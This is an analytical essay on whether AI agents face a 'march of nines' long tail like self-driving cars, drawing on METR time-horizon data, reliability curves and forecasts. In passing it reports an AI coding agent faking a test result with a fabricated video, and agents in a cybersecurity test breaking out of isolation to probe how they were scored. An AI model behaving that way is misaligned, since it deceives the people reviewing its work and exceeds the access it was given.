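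The claim that each additional nine takes the same amount of work is one engineer's impression of one project, and he wasn't sure how many nines the project had gained. As the drive-fail-fix model showed, the claim holds only for some distributions of rare events.

### Patel's objections

Patel's first objection was that driving needs far more reliability than most work. He said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. (His two figures fit someone who drives for a living. At 13,000 miles a year, 400,000 miles takes about 30 years.)

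Karpathy replied that a catastrophic coding mistake every seven years would be "very easy" to make. Patel then weakened his own objection by pointing out that an agent writes code constantly, so it gets through seven years' worth much sooner. A thousand agents working at human speed would do so in less than three days. Waymo's fleet likewise encounters rare road situations sooner than a single driver would.

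Patel also argued that developers had spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which large AI models now supply from the start. If someone waves a car down in an unusual way, a model with general knowledge may recognize the signal without having trained on that gesture. Deploying AI in a new field would then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was unsure how much the models provide without further work. He agreed that they generalize better, but said they still had many gaps and that nobody was getting "magical generalization" out of the box.

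Patel's argument fits Uber and Cruise well, since their cars were failing in ordinary scenes when they missed their target dates. It fits Waymo's recent failures less well. The car that drove into floodwater had already detected the water, so better perception would not have helped. The analogy with a new city also supports both sides, because Waymo spread quickly to new cities in 2026 but had to withdraw from freeways twice.

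Patel also argued that a car must react within a fraction of a second using an onboard computer, so its model has to be small, while an AI doing office work can run in a data centre and take minutes to answer. A commenter on Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023) estimated how much range a Tesla would lose by running a bigger model. Its driving chip used about 36 watts, which reduced the car's range by two-thirds of one percent. Ten times the computing would reduce it by about 6 percent, and a hundred times would severely limit how far the car could go. Karpathy thought Patel was roughly right, though he expected speed to matter for office work too once millions of people were using the AI.

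Finally, Patel said that another copy of an AI model costs very little compared with another car. Karpathy agreed, and called bits "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Low copying costs are a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than driverless taxis once it works, but they have little bearing on how long it takes to get AI working. They also mean that rare failures turn up sooner.

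Karpathy added that the law, insurers and the public would slow AI down as well. People in San Francisco had disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for other kinds of AI.

### Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents

Two months after the interview, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. He wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In April, he told an audience at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the model and that he had trusted it more and more (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

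This is strong evidence against a "decade of agents", at least for programming, but much weaker evidence against the march of nines. Going from agents that mostly fail to agents that mostly succeed gains about one nine, and Karpathy had always said the first one comes easily. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, an agent would have to complete 300 tasks in a row without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 tasks, and 300,000 in a row to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. Users who trust an agent more also check it less, as safety drivers do in cars that seldom need help, so some mistakes may go unnoticed.

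### Other writers on the comparison

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made about a dozen even-odds bets that members of the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten American cities by July 2023. He lost money on them. He had given this a 60 percent chance at the time, and thought in hindsight that 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than one would guess from a system's scores on academic tests.

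He still rejected the idea that reliability would hold back AI in general. Most minutes of driving are easy, he argued, and drivers mainly need to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Few jobs are like that; software engineers, for example, can test their code and think it over instead of making one snap judgment after another. He gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would be as useful to the economy as cheap simulations of human experts.

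When a reader asked Christiano whether he would repeat the bet for July 2028, he said yes. He expected ten of the 50 largest US cities to have driverless taxis in about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo was then in five major cities, and it reached 14 in September 2026. If at least ten of those are among the 50 largest, his estimate was less than a year too early, and he would win the new bet almost two years before its deadline.

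In a comment on someone else's forecast of advanced AI, Christiano objected to the comparison on different grounds. The forecast already assumed that AI could learn as well as a human. Self-driving cars never had that ability, so he thought we could learn little from their slow progress about a system that did.

The psychologist and critic Marcus extended the comparison furthest. After writing about the driverless cars stuck in San Francisco in 2023, he predicted the same trouble for automated doctors, automated psychiatrists, virtual assistants and home robots, "probably for years to come". He expects more complicated fields to produce more surprises. That is plausible, but a field with an enormous number of edge cases can still be easy to automate if mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch.

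Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, looked instead at how developers learn from failures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop in which a better system produces better data, which is then used to improve the system. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours, but self-driving took more than two decades because each round put people on the road at risk and developers could only expand a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this constraint for AI agents that book travel or answer customers, whose mistakes do less harm than crashes but still too much for an AI to learn by making them freely.

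In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that they expected each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to gain as the last. They think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9 to 99.999 percent success before their unpredictable mistakes stop mattering. They acknowledged that they might be wrong, because reliability was rising slowly compared with accuracy but not necessarily in absolute terms, and a straight line through their data would reach 100 percent in three years. They don't believe that projection, because it assumes that the last percentage point is as easy to gain as any other.

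By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck. They still expected AI to affect jobs slowly, because companies have to build products and change how people work. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that there is a gap between capability and reliability but argues that Kapoor and Narayanan use it to play down how much change AI will bring.

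Skorburg (2026) points out in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the order of events is also different this time. Waymo made its cars reliable in a small area before the public could ride in them, whereas AI companies release agents to everyone while the agents are still far from reliable. In driving, the long tail mainly delayed launch. With AI agents, it may cause failures after launch or keep people from using them for serious work. A forecast that AI products will be late can therefore be wrong even if agents do face a long tail.

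Some AI failures that look like part of a long tail are instead caused by missing context. AI could already write a decent email in 2025. But in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) went through emails he had received and concluded that an AI would often lack the context to answer them, such as an earlier conversation or the recipient's preferences. Ho also thinks that many real tasks need at least 95 percent success, but a more reliable model would still lack context that nobody recorded.

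### When a reliability tail causes delay

These arguments suggest five conditions under which rare failures would hold back an AI product as they held back driverless cars:

- **Open-ended situations.** Developers can't list everything that the system will meet.
- **Costly failures.** A single mistake can do more harm than many successes are worth.
- **Late detection.** Nobody notices the mistake until it has done harm.
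- **No retries.** The system can't discard a bad attempt and start again.
- **No human backup.** No person can take over the hard cases in time.

Only the open-endedness creates a long tail. The other four determine whether developers have to deal with the tail before people can use the product. Brooker (2026) similarly argues that how many people can use a software agent depends on how often it makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are, regardless of its peak performance.

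Detection and retries are worth the most, and a short calculation shows why. Let f be the share of attempts that are wrong and d the share of wrong attempts that a check catches. If the check passes every correct attempt and the system retries whenever it rejects one, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = f · (1 − d) / [(1 − f) + f · (1 − d)]

If an agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and a check catches 99 percent of its mistakes, about one in 900 accepted results is wrong. The check adds two nines of reliability without improving the agent. But if the agent is wrong 99 percent of the time, about half of the accepted results are wrong. With a perfect check, even that agent never gives a wrong result, and it has a 99 percent chance of finding a right one within 459 independent attempts.

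### Four kinds of work

| Work | Open-ended | Costly failure | Late detection | No retries | No human backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In emergencies |
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewed code | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | No |
| Unattended software agents | Yes | Depends on their access | Often | Often | Usually |
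| Medical and legal decisions | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Only if nobody knows to ask |

Mathematics is about as open-ended as work can be, but it meets none of the other conditions. In November 2026, an AI system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, certified the result, and experts then worked through and understood it, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* A failed attempt would have wasted only computing time, so although the proof is strong evidence of what AI can discover, it is almost no evidence of how AI would do at a job where every attempt counts.

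Reviewed code is in between. Tests and reviewers catch many mistakes, and a company can usually go back to the previous version, though that doesn't undo a leak. Christiano was right that this makes programming more forgiving than driving, but only if the checks are independent of the agent. In 2025, Dan Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. According to Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Codex named a plausible change, said a test had confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu felt that something was off, tried it by hand, and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

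Luu still found the agent a huge time saver, since the next change it identified was the right one. That verdict is reasonable from someone able to check the agent's work, but a reviewer with ten times as much code to read would have had less time for the suspicion that exposed the video. Remote assistants for driverless cars face the same problem when requests come in faster than they can answer, as happened during the San Francisco power cut that Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes.

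Unattended software agents most resemble driverless cars, especially if they can spend money, delete files or send messages. Their owners can limit the damage by restricting what the agents can access, much as Waymo restricts where its cars may drive. But such limits can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The failure had more to do with what the agents were trying to do than with an unfamiliar situation, but it shows that copies of one model can go wrong together, as Waymo's cars did at the same freeway closures.

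Medical and legal decisions meet most of the conditions, and the harm from a mistake may take months to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. The case shows how late people can discover that a medical system fails. It is not an example of the long tail, because the flaw was in the design and testing and a hospital would encounter it every day.

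Unlike passengers in a driverless taxi, doctors and lawyers can usually take time over a hard case, so an AI that handles routine cases and passes on the rest could be useful long before it handles everything. Koopman's first condition for remote assistance applies here too, because the AI has to recognize which cases are hard. In law, even an expert may not be able to tell whether the AI made a mistake, since two good lawyers may disagree about the best way to argue a case.

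Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between using AI to help a person and using it to replace one. A commenter on Christiano's essay expected assistants to arrive long before replacements, as happened with cars. Assistants can be less reliable than replacements because a person catches their mistakes.

### Four kinds of milestone

Forecasts about AI often omit how reliably it must perform a task. The long tail of edge cases largely determines when AI will reach some milestones, but it hardly affects others.

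| Milestone | Example from driving | Example from general-purpose AI | Does the tail matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done once | Five vehicles finish DARPA's desert course, 2005 | An AI system proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | No |
| Done usually | Delphi's car steers itself for 99 percent of a US crossing, 2015 | An AI completes day-long software tasks at 80 percent success | Very little |
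| Done unsupervised | Waymo opens to the public in Chandler, 2020 | An AI company could do without its human programmers | Yes, within the chosen domain |
| Done across every task in every occupation | Nobody needs a driving licence | AI outperforms professionals in all office work | Yes, everywhere |

Some milestones require only one success, however many attempts fail first. For example, a single proof is enough to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040.

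"Done usually" measures average success across attempts. An 80 percent success rate is only 0.7 nines of reliability, where 90 percent is one nine. A system can meet that standard while failing in every rare situation it encounters.

Karpathy's argument applies to work "done unsupervised". An example is the "Automated Coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Without those engineers, nobody would review the code in the usual way. A company could reach this milestone while its AI still made many mistakes, if it judged that they cost less than going back to human programmers. The number of nines of reliability it needs depends on the company and on what the code does, and the developer may start where the task is easy, as Waymo did in Chandler.

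### A forecast that covers every occupation

The clearest recent example of the broadest milestone comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

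In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The even odds of AGI by 2050 apply only if AGI arrives this century. Given an 80 percent chance of that, the overall chance is 40 percent by 2050 (half of 80) and 60 percent by 2065 (three-quarters of 80), so it passes 50 percent in about 2057. The 2057 date is approximate because it combines medians from different answers.

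Because the definition covers every occupation, a system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants would not count if it fell short at air traffic control. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard, which is likely to be one where rare failures matter most. The system may fail at 10 percent of the tasks in each occupation, which makes the standard easier to meet, but rare situations can still arise in the other 90 percent. The definition sets no failure rate, so panellists may disagree about whether a system that is better on average but occasionally disastrous "outperforms" a human. People had the same argument over whether self-driving cars had arrived.

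The same panel expected AI to succeed on 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. Both groups expected AGI about 20 years later. The long tail can't explain the whole gap, because the AGI milestone also covers hundreds of occupations besides programming and has a limit on cost. Still, the panel expected very capable AI well before 2050, its date for AGI.

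Other definitions move the date by decades. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs, including physical ones, by 2116. A document on METR's website defines AGI as AI that automates "the vast majority" of non-physical work at an expert level. Under that definition, developers could leave the most dangerous jobs until last.

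Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. They also expect people to move on to tasks that AI can't yet do, so the standard keeps rising. The panel's definition partly avoids this by fixing the standard at 2025 performance. The history of driverless taxis supports their main point, since Waymo opened in 2020 and most Americans still have no service six years later.

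### AI that helps to develop AI

Self-driving engineers in 2016 had to write fixes themselves, whereas AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Replying to the Karpathy interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect only as much progress from 2025 to 2035 as in the previous decade, because AI was already speeding up its own development. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

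If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, AI help could shorten the tail a great deal. If four more nines would take eight years at today's pace, but AI help doubled the pace every year, they would take about two years and eight months. Mowshowitz could therefore fully accept Karpathy's march of nines and still reject his estimate of a decade.

The calculation changes if a shortage of experience limits progress. Suppose each nine requires ten times as much real use as the one before, because the remaining failures are ten times as rare. If total use doubles every year, each nine takes 3.3 years, however fast AI writes the repairs. If each nine requires a hundred times as much use, as in the power-law example for cars, it takes 6.6 years.

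The right calculation depends on whether a computer can generate the experience. A computer can run millions of tests overnight and check proofs without needing results from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where learning requires experiments on people or organizations. They add that much of what workers know is not written down and that companies may refuse to share private data, so an AI may have to relearn similar lessons at each company.

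METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because people who study automated AI research disagreed so much about how it would affect the pace of progress. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Faster research may close that gap, but the evidence from programming and mathematics comes mostly from clean work.

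Repairs can also fail, even when AI writes them. Waymo told its regulator that it had repaired the school-bus fault, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. An AI developer can use a model to write a repair in minutes instead of weeks and test it against every recorded case. But if the same model writes both the repair and the tests, it may overlook the same situation in both, and the developer will learn of the gap only when a user encounters it.

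## What measurements of AI agents show about reliability

Most claims about how fast AI agents are improving rest on one measure, the time horizon. METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, introduced it in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. Comparing them shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent's success rate to rise from 50 to 80 percent.

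### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that they earned extra for speed or success, and failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the task's length.

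*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, and by early 2026 METR had about 230. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the agent takes. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

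METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The horizon at any success rate p follows from it:

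p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50 percent horizon is h, and the 80 percent horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, β is about 0.86, and each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

The tasks are more self-contained and clearly specified than most work, and a program can check the answers. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire. An experienced colleague might finish it sooner.

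### Horizons from 2019 to November 2026

The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR revised its task suite and method over this period, so small differences between the figures mean little.

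| Agent | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 50 minutes | – | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | About 1/5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | About 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 1/10 |
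| GPT-6 Astra (reported November 2026) | About a work week | – | – |

Growth has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026.

That figure comes from an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the agents METR was testing. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

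Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours, about a work week. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative. The outcome was near the top of her range. Cotra underestimated the pace of progress, whereas the companies that forecast driverless cars around 2016 overestimated it.

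The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR excluded its public tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

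Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon rose about fivefold and the 80 percent horizon only about two and a half times. This suggests that capability grew faster than reliability, but part of the difference may come from METR's formula, in which occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50 percent horizons of recent models came out up to 35 percent shorter and the 80 percent horizons up to twice as long. A version that gave every model the same slope predicted held-out tasks best. One fifth of the 50 percent horizon is therefore still a sensible first estimate of the 80 percent horizon, though one tenth can't be ruled out. For a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, that means an 80 percent horizon of eight hours or four.

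### Software, mathematics and Tesla's cars

All these figures describe software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and, using a different method, for Tesla's driving software.

| Domain | 50 percent horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
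| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | – | About 20 months |

Tesla's software was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement, or one nine of reliability, takes five and a half years. AI agents' time horizons on software tasks would improve tenfold in 7 to 20 months. This is the only direct comparison between cars and AI agents on a roughly common scale, and it seems to show that cars become reliable much more slowly.

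METR calculated the driving figure differently from the rest, using the mean time between failures instead of timing people on a set of tasks and fitting a slope. This is reasonable if a car is equally likely to fail in every minute, because the 50 percent horizon is then 0.69 times the mean time between failures. For example, a car that fails once an hour on average has a 50 percent chance of driving 42 minutes without failing.

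But this measure has the same weakness as disengagement figures, because the person at the wheel sometimes takes over only as a precaution. The series covers one company, whose product was driver assistance. It doesn't include Waymo, which had been driverless for almost five years by then. Andrej Karpathy recalled two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which implies a pace at least twice as fast as METR's, though he was speaking of an earlier period and perhaps of other failures.

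Driving was also the only entry that did not come from a benchmark. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The gap between driving and software may therefore come partly from comparing real use with tests. METR had no other data from real use, so it could not tell how much of the gap this explains.

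### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Suppose that a task is a long chain of steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that a mistake is equally likely at every point in the chain. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50 percent horizon. An agent has a half-life, like a radioactive element. It completes half of the tasks of length T50, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Kalra and Paddock made the same assumption about cars when they gave every mile an equal chance of a fatal failure.

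Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is T50 · log₂(1/p). For an agent with a 12-hour T50, such as Opus 4.6, the horizons are as follows.

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90 percent | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99 percent | 10 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 1 minute |

Above 90 percent reliability, each additional nine (99 percent, then 99.9 percent) makes the longest task an agent can complete at that reliability about ten times shorter. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day and a half of work would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

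Ord's curve fit the agents of early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported almost 100 percent success on tasks under four minutes and less than 10 percent on tasks over about four hours. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon (T50) was 50 minutes, Ord's formula gives 95 percent at four minutes and 4 percent at four hours.

Ord's constant-hazard model fits later agents less well. Under the model, the 80 percent horizon is always about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the measured horizon is 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the predicted horizon is nearly four hours and the measured one is a little over one hour. These agents failed at short tasks more often than they would have if the hazard were constant. That would happen if some short tasks were much harder for them than others, so that the chance of a mistake per minute varied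 from task to task.

### The lag between 50 and 99 percent

If an agent can do 12-hour tasks half the time, and horizons keep doubling every seven months, the historical pace, its successors would be able to do those tasks 99 percent of the time in about three and a half to four and a half years. Ord's 99 percent horizon is 69 times shorter than his 50 percent horizon, so closing the gap takes 6.1 doublings. METR's curve, with the 80 percent horizon at one fifth of the 50 percent horizon, gives a 99 percent horizon of about 3.5 minutes. That is 207 times shorter than 12 hours, so closing the gap takes 7.7 doublings.

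The table updates this with a 40-hour horizon and the current doubling time, and also includes METR's curve with the lower ratio of one tenth.

| Curve | 99 percent horizon if T50 is 12 hours | 99 percent horizon if T50 is 40 hours | Lag at 7 months per doubling | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, constant hazard | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Logistic, ratio one fifth | 3.5 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
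| Logistic, ratio one tenth | 21 seconds | 1 minute | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |

If the current pace of improvement holds, agents will reach a 99 percent success rate on week-long software tasks between about September 2028 and March 2030. At the historical pace, they would reach it between 2030 and 2033. Waymo took more than a decade to go from its first difficult 100-mile routes to a public service in one suburb, and it needed a failure rate far below 1 percent.

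On Ord's curve, steady growth in time horizons produces the same pattern as Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine of reliability takes about as long as the last. Each nine beyond the first two takes 3.3 more doublings of the time horizon. That is 23 months at the historical pace, within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's years at Tesla suggest, and 12 months at the current pace. People who extrapolate METR's trend and people who cite the march of nines therefore expect the same pattern and disagree about how long each nine takes, though they often argue as if only one of them could be right.

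The calculation assumes that the horizons keep doubling at a constant pace and that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. Both have been roughly true of the horizons at 50 and 80 percent success, and METR expects those at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The calculation also leaves out checks on the agent's work and repeated attempts, either of which could make the lag much shorter.

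The most doubtful assumption is that the failure rate falls towards zero as tasks get shorter. If an agent makes some odd mistake in one attempt in 200, however short the task, its success rate never reaches 99.9 percent. METR tried a curve with a ceiling at 99.5 percent, a figure taken from research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If the ceiling stayed the same while horizons doubled, the trend would not show this reliability problem at all. If people have a ceiling too, though, companies already know how to work around it by having other people check the work.

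### Why nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80 percent reliability. Measuring higher levels would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also heavily affect the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, a perfect agent scores 99 percent.

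Showing a failure rate below one in 100 would take 300 successes in a row, all on different tasks of similar length. METR's whole suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, in about 80 groups of similar tasks, and they ranged in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Running each task more often doesn't make up for the shortage, because further attempts at the same task provide little evidence about other tasks.

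METR's own test shows that its fitted curve is unreliable at high success rates. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task of under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Extending the curves to 99 percent success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for the real results and about four minutes for the altered ones. Four minutes is plainly too low, because the agent never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes in the altered results.

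The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes.

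Half of the 99 percent horizons in the table fall between two and 30 minutes. A slight improvement could raise an agent's 99 percent horizon from two minutes to 30 almost at once, nearly four doublings on METR's scale, but the next tenfold gain would take much longer. The lag is roughly a few years at recent rates, and an agent's real 99 percent horizon could easily be ten times longer or shorter than the figure in the table.

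### Repeated runs of the same task

Different kinds of failure can produce the same success rate, and none of these curves distinguishes between them. If an agent makes random errors at a uniform rate, it would fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, and a better model would make fewer errors on every kind of task. If an agent has a heavy tail of separate weaknesses, each of which rarely matters, it would fail the same tasks every time, for reasons that differ from task to task. Fixing one weakness would then do little for the others.

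Running an agent several times on the same tasks helps show whether it fails at random or consistently fails particular tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

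GPT-5 got the same result on all six runs for about two-thirds of the tasks. If it had had an even chance of success on every attempt, that would have happened only 3 percent of the time. A uniform error rate therefore describes GPT-5 poorly, which also explains why Ord's curve doesn't fit it well. Retrying would also help GPT-5 less than it would help an agent that fails at random. With a perfect check and unlimited attempts, such an agent would eventually complete every task, but GPT-5 would have completed only about two-thirds.

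A heavy tail would produce persistent failures, but the tasks GPT-5 never solved might also have all needed one skill that it lacked. A better model could then solve many of them at once. Something like this happened between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 fell short of a perfect score on six of METR's public tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did as follows.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
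|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Getting a language model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25 percent | 100 percent |
| Repairing a damaged model | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Predicting how models improve with size | 25 percent | 86 percent |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0 percent | 83 percent |
| Judging which of two things does worse | 0 percent | 0 percent |

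With one new model, Opus 4.6, two tasks went from complete failure to usual success, three more improved greatly, and one did not improve. Improvement on five tasks at once would not happen if the failures were like Koopman's hundred thousand kinds of surprise, where each repair removes only one. But four of the six tasks come from the same small set of machine-learning problems, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

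Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues at Princeton were less hopeful because they found that agents' reliability was rising more slowly than their accuracy. This is compatible with METR's result, since a model can learn to solve a whole family of new tasks and still be inconsistent on tasks near the limit of its ability.

### Code changes that pass the tests

In a benchmark, a program decides whether the agent succeeded, but in real work a person usually does. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on their answers. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports METR's finding that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the code changes that pass. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

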